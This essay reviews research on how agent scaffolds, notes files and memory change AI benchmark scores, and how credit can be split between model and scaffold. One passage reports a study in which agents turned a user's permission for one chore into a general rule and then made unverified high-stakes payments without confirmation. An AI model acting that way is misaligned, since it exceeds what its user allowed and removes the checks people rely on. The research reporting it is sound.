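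Mainen also shuffled the index so that its entries pointed to the wrong pages. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the 500 entries fell from 94% to 58%, although it was also 94% with no index. This resembles the case of Twin Otto's notebook. Shuffling the index gives better evidence of dependence than removing it, because the result shows that the model was acting on the index's contents.

In a further test the entries were facts from an encyclopedia, and the agent had to go through two levels of index. With 200 entries, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 27%, and in most runs it used up its allowance of text without opening a single page of facts. Mainen attributes this to the model recognising the topics and answering from its training instead of looking them up. That may be right, but familiar topics can't be the whole explanation, because the model got every answer right with the same 200 facts and a single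 level of index. It also handled two levels well when the entries were plain numbers. Mainen doesn't report this test for GPT-5.4.

Mainen concludes from these results that a model with an indexed file system is a different cognitive system, and that the files partly constitute its ability to reason. This holds only if the files are "actually consulted rather than bypassed". A model that ignores its files and answers from its training is what Mainen calls a "closed" system.

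The condition is useful for measuring dependence, since an agent can't depend on a page it never opens. But it doesn't establish that the files are part of the thinking when the agent does open them. The theorem gives the size of the saving, which is the same whether the embedded or the extended view is right.

### Removing notes and changing them

For a language model, the counterpart of the artefact-free control is a fresh session without notes from earlier work. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) compared such sessions with ones that included notes in six recent models, and found that notes can change behaviour drastically, in this case for the worse.

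In one experiment by Liang and colleagues, an agent did small programming chores, such as deleting an out-of-date file. When it asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking, and the agent made a note of this. One note read, in part, "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". The agent was then given simulated tasks with much more at stake, such as a large payment to an account that nobody had verified. Without notes, two Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, almost never acted without the necessary check. With notes, Sonnet 4.6 acted without it in 66–81% of attempts, depending on the type of task, and Opus 4.7 in 35–58%.

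Giving the agents the full transcript of the earlier conversation instead of their own notes usually had a smaller effect, although the transcript contained everything the notes were based on. In their notes, the agents had broadened what the user said, turning permission for one chore into a general rule. So what an agent writes down matters, not only whether it has a record. However, reading the notes was not enough to predict the danger, because broader notes did not consistently lead to more unsafe actions.

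Removing an agent's notes can also mislead an assessor about why the notes helped. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that improve by storing records of earlier tasks. One of these agents keeps only short summaries of lessons learned. When the researchers removed the summaries, the agent did worse on all four groups of web-browsing tasks they tried. But when they garbled the summaries, swapped them for irrelevant ones, or replaced them with meaningless characters, the scores barely changed and sometimes rose slightly.

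If meaningless characters work as well as a summary, the agent isn't remembering anything from the summary. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the text may help merely by being there, or through its style. Agents in their other experiments did use full records of past attempts, and usually did much worse when the researchers replaced these with records of unrelated tasks. According to the researchers, one reason agents didn't use the content of the summaries is that many were too vague to guide anyone. The notes in the study by Liang and colleagues may have had such strong effects because a note not to ask for confirmation, unlike a vague summary, is a direct instruction.

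The same doubt applies to the 15 extra repairs that the imaginary repair agent made with its notes file. To find out whether the content of the notes led to them, an assessor would also have to run the agent with notes from another program. If it still fixed as many faults, the notes file would be helping for some reason other than memory.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a note is useless because deleting it makes no difference. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, point out that the agent may simply never have retrieved it. They split the value of a stored memory into two factors:

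value = chance of retrieval × benefit once retrieved.

Suppose a note about refunds would raise the chance of a successful repair by 40 percentage points whenever the model read it, but the scaffold retrieves it in only 5% of the repairs where it is relevant. Across all relevant repairs, the note then adds an average of two points. If the scaffold never retrieves it, deleting it changes nothing, so a deletion test can't distinguish it from a worthless note.

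Behnam and Wang measured how common this problem is on LongMemEval and LoCoMo, two sets of questions about long conversations in which the memories needed for each correct answer are known. They could not measure the benefit of 54% of the required memories in LongMemEval and 67% in LoCoMo, because the system did not retrieve them. To address this, they reserve a few places in the prompt for memories chosen at random, so that each one is sometimes included. This made it only moderately easier to tell required memories from the rest. Given one memory of each kind, their method ranked the required one higher 66% of the time, compared with 54% before the change and 50% for guessing.

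## How much does a score change when only the scaffold changes?

In experiments that keep the model fixed and swap the scaffold, scores have changed by as little as almost nothing and as much as nearly 48 percentage points. When recent models work in finished programming products, the difference is usually a few points, often no more than between two runs of the same agent. The difference tends to be larger when one of the scaffolds suits the task or the model badly. Even when scores match, one scaffold can cost several times as much to run as another.

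### Gaps of ten points or more

The largest gaps come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI agents. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects its results on a reduced version of SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in SWE-Agent, a scaffold built for software repair, but only 34% in the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini lost nearly 48 points. These are leaderboard entries rather than a designed experiment, and the scaffolds differ in many ways at once, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

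*AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on ten long scenarios, each a chain of tasks such as building a game and then adding features to it. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 50.8% in the researchers' own scaffold and 71.3% in the one supplied by its maker, Anthropic, a gain of 20.5 points. The same switch raised GLM-4.6's score by 10.6 points and lowered Kimi K2 Thinking's by 5.9. The sample is so small that a single scenario going from complete failure to full marks would raise the average by ten points, and the paper gives no margins of error.

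Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a more careful comparison and published the hypotheses and design before collecting any data. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that call for web browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Five models attempted 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2), three times each, in three scaffolds:

- ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting in a single loop;
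- planner-actor-rater, in which the same model plays three roles, planning the work, doing it and reviewing the answer;
- planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a plan without using tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

Starace predicted that on Level 1, at least one model would have a gap of ten points or more between its best and worst scaffolds, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 23 points. Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap in the study, 28 points on Level 2, where it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater.

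The 28-point gap excludes runs cut short by a fault in Anthropic's interface. The fault stopped 43 of Opus's 258 planner-actor-rater runs on Level 2 and none of its ReAct runs. If those 43 runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points (95% interval 6 to 22), and if they count as successes, it is 31 points. Unlike the other two scaffolds, ReAct had a web browser instead of a search tool and had no text editor, so some of the gap may come from the tools rather than from how the scaffold organised the work.

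### Gaps of a few points

In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) tested the common belief that a model does best in its maker's scaffold. The 80 tasks were 61 changes to private software and 19 programming-contest problems, chosen because the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Each model attempted every task twice in its maker's scaffold and twice in a neutral scaffold, deepagents. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's scaffold and 50.0% in the neutral one. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's scaffold and 54.4% in the neutral one.

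Both differences are about one point, but they are uncertain. The 95% interval for the effect of using the maker's scaffold runs from 10 points worse to 7.5 points better for Opus, and from 4.4 worse to 6.9 better for GPT-5.5. The experiment therefore found no advantage for either kind of scaffold, but didn't rule out a moderate one.

The average for Opus also hides two opposite results. Anthropic's scaffold did 9.0 points worse on the software tasks and 23.7 points better on the contest problems, and these nearly cancel:

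(61/80) × (−9.0) + (19/80) × 23.7 ≈ −1.2.

Arjmandi divided the tasks this way after seeing the results, and only 19 were contest problems, so the pattern needs a new test. GPT-5.5 could not show the same pattern because it solved every contest problem with both scaffolds.

The result also depended on how runs that hit the time limit were scored. Opus ran out of time in 32 of its 160 attempts in the neutral scaffold, but only once in Anthropic's. Arjmandi graded whatever code the agent had written by then, and 11 of the 32 passed. Under the rule in an earlier design document, all such runs would have counted as failures, and the neutral scaffold would have trailed by about six points instead of leading by one.

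*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared three widely used programming scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Code and OpenCode are full products with long instructions and special tools for searching and editing files. The third, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model little more than a command line. Seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks in all three scaffolds, and four of them also attempted a set of 445 tasks.

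No scaffold consistently scored highest. On the larger set, Liu and Han could rule out a gap of more than five points in eight of the twelve comparisons of two scaffolds running the same model. Averaged over the four models, the scores of Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

The exceptions went in opposite directions. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds on the larger set, but with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks. These are interaction effects, meaning that the scaffold's effect depends on the model. Someone who tested OpenCode with only one of these models would draw the wrong conclusion about how it performs with the other.

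*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a similar result for three recent open-weight models (GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling) run in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. Differences between tasks accounted for 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, differences between models for 2.7%, and differences between scaffolds for 0.3%.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) provides weaker evidence because it covers only 50 tasks, each run once for every combination of two models and three scaffolds. For the same model, pass rates differed between scaffolds by 0 to 8 points. The largest difference had a 95% interval from 0 to 18 points, and the intervals for the others included zero.

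### What a rerun can do

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus in which unchanged agents were each run ten times on SWE-bench Verified. The gap between an agent's highest and lowest scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points across agents. A three-point gap between two scaffolds, each run once, could easily be noise.

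Liu and Han measured the scaffold's effect directly by counting the tasks that one run passed and another failed. Two runs of the same agent typically had different results on 13% of the hardest tasks, and so did two runs of the same model in different scaffolds. Two runs of different models in the same scaffold had different results on 26%.

On 45 tasks, 13% is about six tasks. If one scaffold won all six, it would lead by 13 points. Six coin tosses all land the same way about 3% of the time, so a study that compares many pairs of scaffolds will sometimes produce even a lead this large by luck. Even on 445 tasks, running each scaffold once reliably detects only gaps of about five points or more.

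DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other in the first run of the larger set. In the second run, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Across both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant, so the second run alone could have been misleading.

Noise can therefore explain most of the small gaps, but not a drop from 68% to 34%. Zhang and colleagues also ran their own experiment twice and found similar gaps of 9 to 14 points in the first run and 8 to 12 in the second.

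### A missing part matters more than a long list of parts

In that experiment, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 each attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in three scaffolds. The minimal scaffold kept the whole conversation, did not retry failed tool calls and did not check the model's work. The full scaffold shortened the conversation, retried failed calls, checked each step and could return to an earlier state when something went wrong. Moving from the minimal to the full scaffold raised the scores of GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 by 8.5 points each and that of GLM-5.1 by 13. Within any one scaffold, the models' scores differed by at most 5 points.

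Zhang and colleagues conclude that, on long tasks with comparable models, the scaffold often matters more than the model. In their data, scores varied 7.8 times as much between scaffolds as between models. But they picked three models with almost equal scores on a coding leaderboard and built three scaffolds to be very different, which makes a high ratio likely. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the model accounted for nine times as much variation as the scaffold. Either ratio could be right for the models and scaffolds tested, but neither applies to AI agents in general.

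A simple scaffold can work well, since mini-SWE-agent is very bare and still kept up with Claude Code. In separate tests, Liu and Han also removed Claude Code's file-editing tools and its command line. Each time, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual score on the 45 hardest tasks, presumably because it could do the same work in other ways.

Zhang and colleagues' minimal scaffold may have done worse partly because they stopped every run after 50 steps. In their logs, the model often found a plausible repair in this scaffold, then ran out of steps or lost track of its earlier work. On Liu and Han's hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash took about 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent. A strict step limit lowers the score of a scaffold that needs many steps, even if it would eventually succeed.

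Sometimes the problem is the connection between the scaffold and the test. Liu and Han cite a study by Zheng, Han and colleagues in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. That 54-point gap is weak evidence of how well the scaffold helps a model to think. On a smaller scale, two scaffolds in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* used a different copy of a supporting program from the grader's, and this crashed the grader in 13 trials.

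### When the task outruns the context window

Some scaffolds shorten the conversation as it grows, which should matter most when the whole conversation doesn't fit in the model's context window. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested this with a window of only 20,480 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. One version of the scaffold supplied the full conversation. The other shortened old tool results as the window filled, and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled.

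The second version raised complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169, or from 25% to 43%. It also helped three other models without adjustment. Lewis changed two things at once, so the shortening may not explain the whole gain. The context window was far smaller than those of current leading models, so we shouldn't expect a gain this large when the window has plenty of room.

Shortening the conversation can even lower an agent's score. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added one component at a time to mini-SWE-agent and tested it on ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which the agent has to write a whole program from scratch. A component that compressed the conversation cut the text sent to the model by 54% for Qwen3.7-Max and 77% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but also lowered their scores by 4.9 and 3.9 points. The agent probably lost details of the requirements that it needed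 later.

Overflowing the context window also lowers a score less when the model would have failed the task anyway. In one run, 11 of Qwen3.8-27B's 45 attempts at the hardest tasks overflowed the window because mini-SWE-agent never shortens the conversation. Most of those attempts were at tasks the model also failed in the other two scaffolds.

A related limit, the provider's cap on the length of a single reply, probably explains much of OpenCode's poor result with the same model. When Qwen3.8-27B reached the cap, Claude Code prompted it to continue, but OpenCode did not. On the larger set, 34 of OpenCode's attempts ended this way, and 33 of them failed. Liu and Han then reran the affected tasks with a higher cap, and the number of passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. That fits the explanation, although a rise of this size could still be chance (p = 0.076).

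### Training with a particular scaffold

Li and colleagues suggest that Claude Opus 4.5 did so well in Anthropic's scaffold because Anthropic had trained it to work with such tools and instructions. Training can have this effect. In an experiment by Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, which Liu and Han cite, models given extra training on records from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when they moved to another. Without this training, the same models varied far less.

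Results for later commercial models suggest that running in their own developer's scaffold helps them only slightly in programming. Opus 4.8 did no better overall in Anthropic's scaffold than in Arjmandi's neutral one. On the 391 tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 completed in all three of Liu and Han's scaffolds, it scored about two points higher in Claude Code, but the difference was not significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. On the hardest tasks, it did no better in Claude Code. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 of the 45 hardest tasks in DeepSeek's own scaffold, compared with 19 to 23 in the other three.

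This doesn't refute the explanation for the 20.5-point gain, because *AgencyBench* used an older model and different kinds of work, such as games and websites. But nobody has tested that explanation by training two copies of Opus 4.5 with different scaffolds. With only ten scenarios, luck or some other difference between the scaffolds could also have produced much of the gain.

### Do scaffold effects shrink as models improve?

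On the harder questions, Opus, the strongest of the three Claude models, depended most on its scaffold. Leaving out the runs with the interface fault, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 26 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds because they might need less help. This held only on the easier questions, where the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus.

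ReAct had different tools from the other two scaffolds, which complicates this result. Those two had the same tools, so the gap between them is a fairer test of how the scaffold organises the work. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Level 2, counting runs that ended in an error as failures. The last column gives the gap between the two scaffolds with the same tools.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap with the same tools |
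|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 42.6 | 22.5 | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 62.0 | 59.7 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 69.8 | 65.5 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 4.3 |

With the same tools, Haiku was by far the most sensitive to the scaffold. Its gap on Level 1 was 23 points, and no other model's was more than 6. This fits the original prediction better than Starace's main analysis does. But the result depends heavily on one weak model, and Gemini's gap of almost 11 points shows that a strong model can still be sensitive. The better scaffold also varied by model. The three Claude models did better with a rater, while Gemini and GPT-5.5 did better with a plan written in advance.

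Hu and colleagues compared two scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, using five Qwen and five DeepSeek models. On 300 software-repair tasks, OpenCode's lead fell from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 points with the much stronger Qwen3.7-Max. The DeepSeek models showed no steady trend. OpenCode's lead was very small with the oldest model, larger with some of the middle ones, and only 0.6 points with the strongest.

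The paper gives no margins of error for these results. For the Qwen models, OpenCode's lead shrank from about 18 tasks to 8. In Liu and Han's reruns, two runs disagreed on 13% of the tasks. At that rate, two runs here would disagree on 39 of the 300 tasks, and chance alone would often give one scaffold a lead of about six. The ten-task drop is therefore weak evidence that the scaffold's effect shrank, although the gradual narrowing across the five models strengthens it somewhat.

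Hu and colleagues found the reverse on the more open-ended work in ProgramBench, where only the strongest models consistently did better in OpenCode. On all 200 tasks, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 8.8 points with Qwen3.7-Max and 7.3 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and Claude Code did slightly better still. A plausible explanation is that a strong model can repair a small fault without much help, while a weak model can't make good use of elaborate tools on a large project. The scaffold would then matter most for tasks near the limit of what the model can do, and those tasks would change as models improve.

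The newest results fit this explanation but can't confirm it. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93–95% of the 391 tasks in every scaffold, so even a perfect scaffold could have added only 5–7 points. It solved 36 to 38 of the 45 hardest tasks, depending on the scaffold. That left more room for improvement, but 45 tasks are too few to detect a modest effect. To find out whether scaffolds still matter for such a model, researchers would need a large set of tasks that it fails about half the time.

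### The same score at a different price

An agent normally sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so its cost depends on both the scaffold and the number of steps. Suppose the scaffold sends p tokens of instructions and tool descriptions each time, every step adds h tokens to the conversation, and the agent takes n steps. If the scaffold never shortens the conversation, the model reads a total of

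np + hn(n − 1)/2 tokens.

Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with each step, while mini-SWE-agent sends only 800. But on the hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 104 steps in Claude Code and 141 in mini-SWE-agent. If each step also resends the whole conversation so far, mini-SWE-agent uses more tokens in total when each step adds more than about 360 tokens to the conversation. In Liu and Han's experiment, mini-SWE-agent, the lightest scaffold, did use the most tokens with this model.

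With GLM-5.3-Flash, the difference was much larger and went the other way. A solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, though the number of tasks solved did not detectably differ. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* likewise found that Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in the Pi scaffold, while GLM-5.3 used about the same amount in all three scaffolds.

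Vats and Golev report a far larger difference, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as a scaffold called Goose. But the scaffolds reported their usage differently. Goose's figures for one of the models average only about 750 tokens per step, which is less than mini-SWE-agent's instructions and tool descriptions alone. Goose probably didn't count all the text it resent at each step, in which case the real difference is much smaller.

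Arjmandi made a similar mistake and corrected it. The first version of the paper reported that Opus 4.8 cost 2.6 times as much per solved task in the neutral scaffold as in Anthropic's. The software that recorded usage had counted some of the neutral scaffold's text twice, because the two scaffolds reported stored text differently. The corrected ratio is between 1.3 and 1.6. However, 58 of the Claude runs left no usage record. Depending on which scaffold incurred the missing costs, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3, so it is unclear which scaffold was cheaper for Opus.

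## Can credit be divided between the model, the scaffold and the people who built it?

Anyone with enough test results can divide a score between a model and a scaffold, but the shares depend on the rule they choose. When a scaffold helps some models more than others, several sensible rules divide the score differently. The designers are harder to credit because their work went into both the model and the scaffold, and sometimes into preparing for a particular test.

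### Two orders, two answers

Suppose model A passes 20 of 100 tasks in a bare loop that does little more than run its tool calls, and 60 in a full scaffold. Model B passes 50 in the bare loop and 70 in the full scaffold.

| | Bare | With the scaffold | Gain from the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Model B | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| Gain from using B | 30 | 10 | |

A company that moves from model A without the scaffold to model B with it gains 50 points, from 20 to 70. The model's apparent share of that gain depends on which change comes first, even though the final agent is the same. If the company changes the model first, the score rises to 50 and then to 70, so the model seems to account for 30 points and the scaffold for 20. If it adds the scaffold first, the score rises to 60 and then to 70, so the model seems to account for only 10.

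The answers differ because of an interaction effect. If the gains added up, B with the scaffold would score 20 + 30 + 40 = 90. It scores 70, so whichever change is counted second is credited with 20 points less than if it were counted first.

A common remedy is the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, which averages each contributor's gain over every possible order:

model: (30 + 10)/2 = 20

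scaffold: (40 + 20)/2 = 30.

Under this rule, the shares always add up to the total. Two contributors that make the same difference in every combination get equal shares, and one that never makes a difference gets nothing. Shapley proved in 1953 that no other rule meets these conditions and also ensures that a contributor's shares in two separate games add up to its share in the two games combined.

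But in this example, switching to B adds 10 points for a company that already has the scaffold and 30 for one that doesn't, so the gain is never 20. The Shapley value is a reasonable way to split a bonus between two teams of engineers, but it doesn't show which team the company should fund next.

The shares also depend on what we count as one contributor. Suppose the scaffold consists of a notes file and a tool for searching it, and each is useless without the other. There are now three contributors and six possible orders. The model adds 30 points in the four orders where at least one part of the scaffold is still missing, and 10 in the other two, so its share is

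(4 × 30 + 2 × 10)/6 ≈ 23.3.

The model's share has gone up by more than three points just because we listed the scaffold as two items.

### Shares of variance

Researchers who test many combinations often report shares of variance instead. Variance measures how widely the scores spread around their average. If the company runs each of the four combinations equally often, the scaffold accounts for 64% of the variance, the model for 29% and the interaction for 7%. If only one run in fifty leaves out the scaffold, as might happen in a survey of agents in actual use, the model's share rises to 58% and the scaffold's falls to 38%, even though the four scores are unchanged.

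The geneticist Richard Lewontin raised this problem in 1974 about attempts to divide human differences between genes and environment. *Diversity and its causes* recounts that he had earlier attacked Jensen's claim that genes explained a difference in IQ between Black and white people, but his later argument was more general. Lewontin wrote that the shares depend on "the actual distribution of genotypes and environments in the particular population sampled". If everyone grew up in the same environment, it would account for none of the variance, even though nobody could grow up without one.

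Similarly, a scaffold that every tested agent shares accounts for 0% of the variance, even if no agent could manage without it. *Interactionism, Post-interactionism, and Causal Complexity* attributes to Lewontin and others the stronger conclusion that in genetics and development we can't truly divide the variation in a trait among its causes. For agents, the weaker conclusion that a variance share depends on the models and scaffolds tested is enough to make the share useless without a list of them.

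### Right answers without scientific reasoning

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) varied the model and the scaffold independently. Their testing framework, Corral, covers eight kinds of scientific work, from running molecular simulations to identifying unknown metal ions in a solution. They ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B in two scaffolds each, for more than 25,000 runs in total.

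Researchers gave each model separate questions about each kind of work and estimated its knowledge and reasoning ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They then used these estimates, together with the scaffold and the task, to predict whether the agent would succeed. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the kind and scope of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

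Lewontin's point applies here because the two scaffolds were very similar. In one, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls in a single stream of text, and in the other it returns tool calls in a structured format. The researchers kept everything else the same and counted the tools as part of the task. The models differed much more, since GPT-4o was a 2024 version and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out more than a year later. The low figure shows that this choice of format matters little, but not that scaffolds in general matter little.

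The researchers also looked at how the agents reached their answers. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of runs as hypotheses, tests, evidence and so on, and these labels agreed closely with those of human experts on 25 runs. In 68% of the sampled runs, the agent gathered evidence and then ignored it. In 53%, it proposed a hypothesis it never tested. It revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%.

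Yet agents came close to full marks on some tasks. They generally did best on tasks with a well-defined procedure, which were also the tasks where they ignored evidence most often, in 82% of runs. An agent that carries out a sound procedure can get the right answer without weighing the evidence. In the easier molecular simulations, the task prescribes the procedure, so the people who wrote the task deserve part of the credit.

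Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that these habits belong to the model and that better scaffolds alone can't correct them. Their best evidence comes from starting agents off with steps copied from an earlier successful run. One or two steps were enough to help on tasks with a set procedure. On tasks such as working out a molecule's structure, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. But the labelled runs all came from one of the two scaffolds, and the researchers didn't test a scaffold that rejects an answer until the agent has checked it against the evidence. They also used models that are now well behind the best. The habits may be as hard to correct as the researchers say, but tests on two similar scaffolds aren't enough to show that.

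### One scaffold, opposite effects

CORE-Bench is a benchmark in which an agent has to rerun the code behind a published paper and report one of its results. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested several models in several scaffolds on a corrected version with 39 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% in a scaffold called CORE-Agent and 82.1% in OpenCode. GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% in CORE-Agent and 84.6% in OpenCode.

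Moving from CORE-Agent to OpenCode therefore lowered Opus's score by about 18 points and raised GPT-5.4's by about 33. The average change, a gain of about 8 points, matches neither result. GPT-5.4 had a higher reasoning setting in OpenCode, but this probably explains little of the difference, because the same change of setting raised its score only from 94.9% to 97.4% in OpenAI's own scaffold.

Judging by the logs, one reason may be how the agents read figures. Many tasks include a question about a figure in the paper, which an agent can often answer either from the text its code prints or by looking at the finished picture. GPT-5.4 looked at a picture in 56% of its CORE-Agent runs but only 1% of its runs in OpenAI's scaffold. Opus 4.6 did so in 31% of its CORE-Agent runs and 3% of its Claude Code runs. Agents that looked at the picture passed 93% of the time when the original code had run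 properly, but only about half the time when they had given up on that code.

In one task, the links to the data were broken. GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a figure from the wrong experiment. Opus 4.6, in the same scaffold, repaired the links, ran the code and passed. GPT-5.4 passed too when it ran in OpenCode. The failure in CORE-Agent required both the broken links and GPT-5.4's poor reaction to them, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage each contributed.

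Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with both the CORE-Agent and OpenCode scaffolds, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since results also vary when the same agent is rerun. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that the effects of the model and the scaffold are "not cleanly separable", because the scaffold limits which approaches are available and the model determines how well the agent uses them.

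### What an interaction doesn't prove

Malafouris makes the stronger claim that the stone is part of the knapper's intention. If human and material agency can't be separated, there is no distinct human share to measure. The CORE-Bench results are not experimental proof that the same is true of models and scaffolds, though they can look like it.

A model and its scaffold can interact strongly and still be separate things. If each of two keys opens a different door, the effect of changing the key depends entirely on the door, but the key isn't part of the door. We can discover this interaction only because we can try each key in each door. Nadgir and colleagues found the interaction between model and scaffold in the same way, by moving a model from one scaffold to another.

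An interaction can also disappear when we change the scale. In the example with models A and B, the scaffold cuts A's failures from 80 to 40 and B's from 50 to 30. If it had cut B's to 25, it would have halved the failures of both. There would still be an interaction in points, because A would gain 40 and B only 25, but none in the proportion of failures removed. Whether two things share agency surely can't depend on which scale we choose.

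Finding no interaction wouldn't refute Malafouris either. If a notes file added 15 repairs to every model's score, Clark and Chalmers could still call the file part of the agent's memory.

Malafouris could reply that a model in a new scaffold is a different contributor, just as a knapper with a different stone forms different intentions. That position is consistent, but it comes from the theory, not the scores. The scores support only the narrower claim that no single number describes what a model or a scaffold adds in every combination.

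### Knowledge that people put in

None of these calculations measures how much the designers contributed. A scaffold might contain the answers to the test or a general way of storing notes. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks, had to deal with this difference when it set the rules for its latest one.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a collection of short games meant to test how efficiently an agent learns something new. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and nobody tells it the rules or the goal. Its score on a level is

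(human actions/agent's actions)²,

up to a limit, where the human figure comes from people playing the game for the first time. An agent that takes 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 therefore gets 1%. When the benchmark came out in spring 2026, the best model scored 0.5%.

At first, the foundation barred task-specific scaffolds from its official leaderboard. It wanted to measure the general intelligence of models, not "the amount of human intelligence that went into designing" a system for these games. To show how misleading scores from such scaffolds could be, it released one that gets 100% on every public game by replaying the moves of human players. Those players clearly deserve all the credit for its score.

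Credit is harder to divide when a hand-built scaffold still needs a model. The foundation hired researchers to build scaffolds around three public games, then tested the scaffolds on the whole public set, most of which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with one of the researchers' scaffolds and 0% without. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the scaffold. The foundation concludes that success on games the builders know doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones.

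That warning is probably right in general, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. TR87 is not among the three games that the foundation says the builders targeted. The scaffold may have contained a strategy that happened to suit TR87 and not BP35, whether or not anyone had prepared for either game. The result does show that Opus 4.6 could read the grid and play well with the right help, so its 0% without a scaffold did not mean it was incapable of playing the game.

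The Shapley value can't show where the strategy came from. If the scaffold also scores 0% without a model, averaging the two orders gives the model and the scaffold half of the 97.1 points each. The split would be the same whether the scaffold contained a general method for exploring games or instructions for winning this one.

### Two ways of remembering

A scaffold can also be too bare to be a neutral test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the foundation's minimal software made models lose earlier information. The software deleted a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the game record once it passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped text with a summary, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

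OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but neither change gives the model a hint about any game. ARC Prize now recognises two scaffolds and reports their results separately. The Standard scaffold lets a model carry forward the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's features for managing context, such as retaining the model's private reasoning and compacting long conversations.

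In September 2026 the foundation published results for GPT-6 Astra on games it keeps off the public internet. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores in percent for six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
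| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

Raising Astra's effort from low to maximum added 45 points in the Standard scaffold but less than one in the Provider Adapter, partly because the score there was already near its ceiling. How much Astra gained from reasoning longer therefore depended on how the scaffold handled its memory. The better memory also made the maximum-effort run cheaper, at $17,332 in the Provider Adapter compared with $26,098 in the Standard scaffold.

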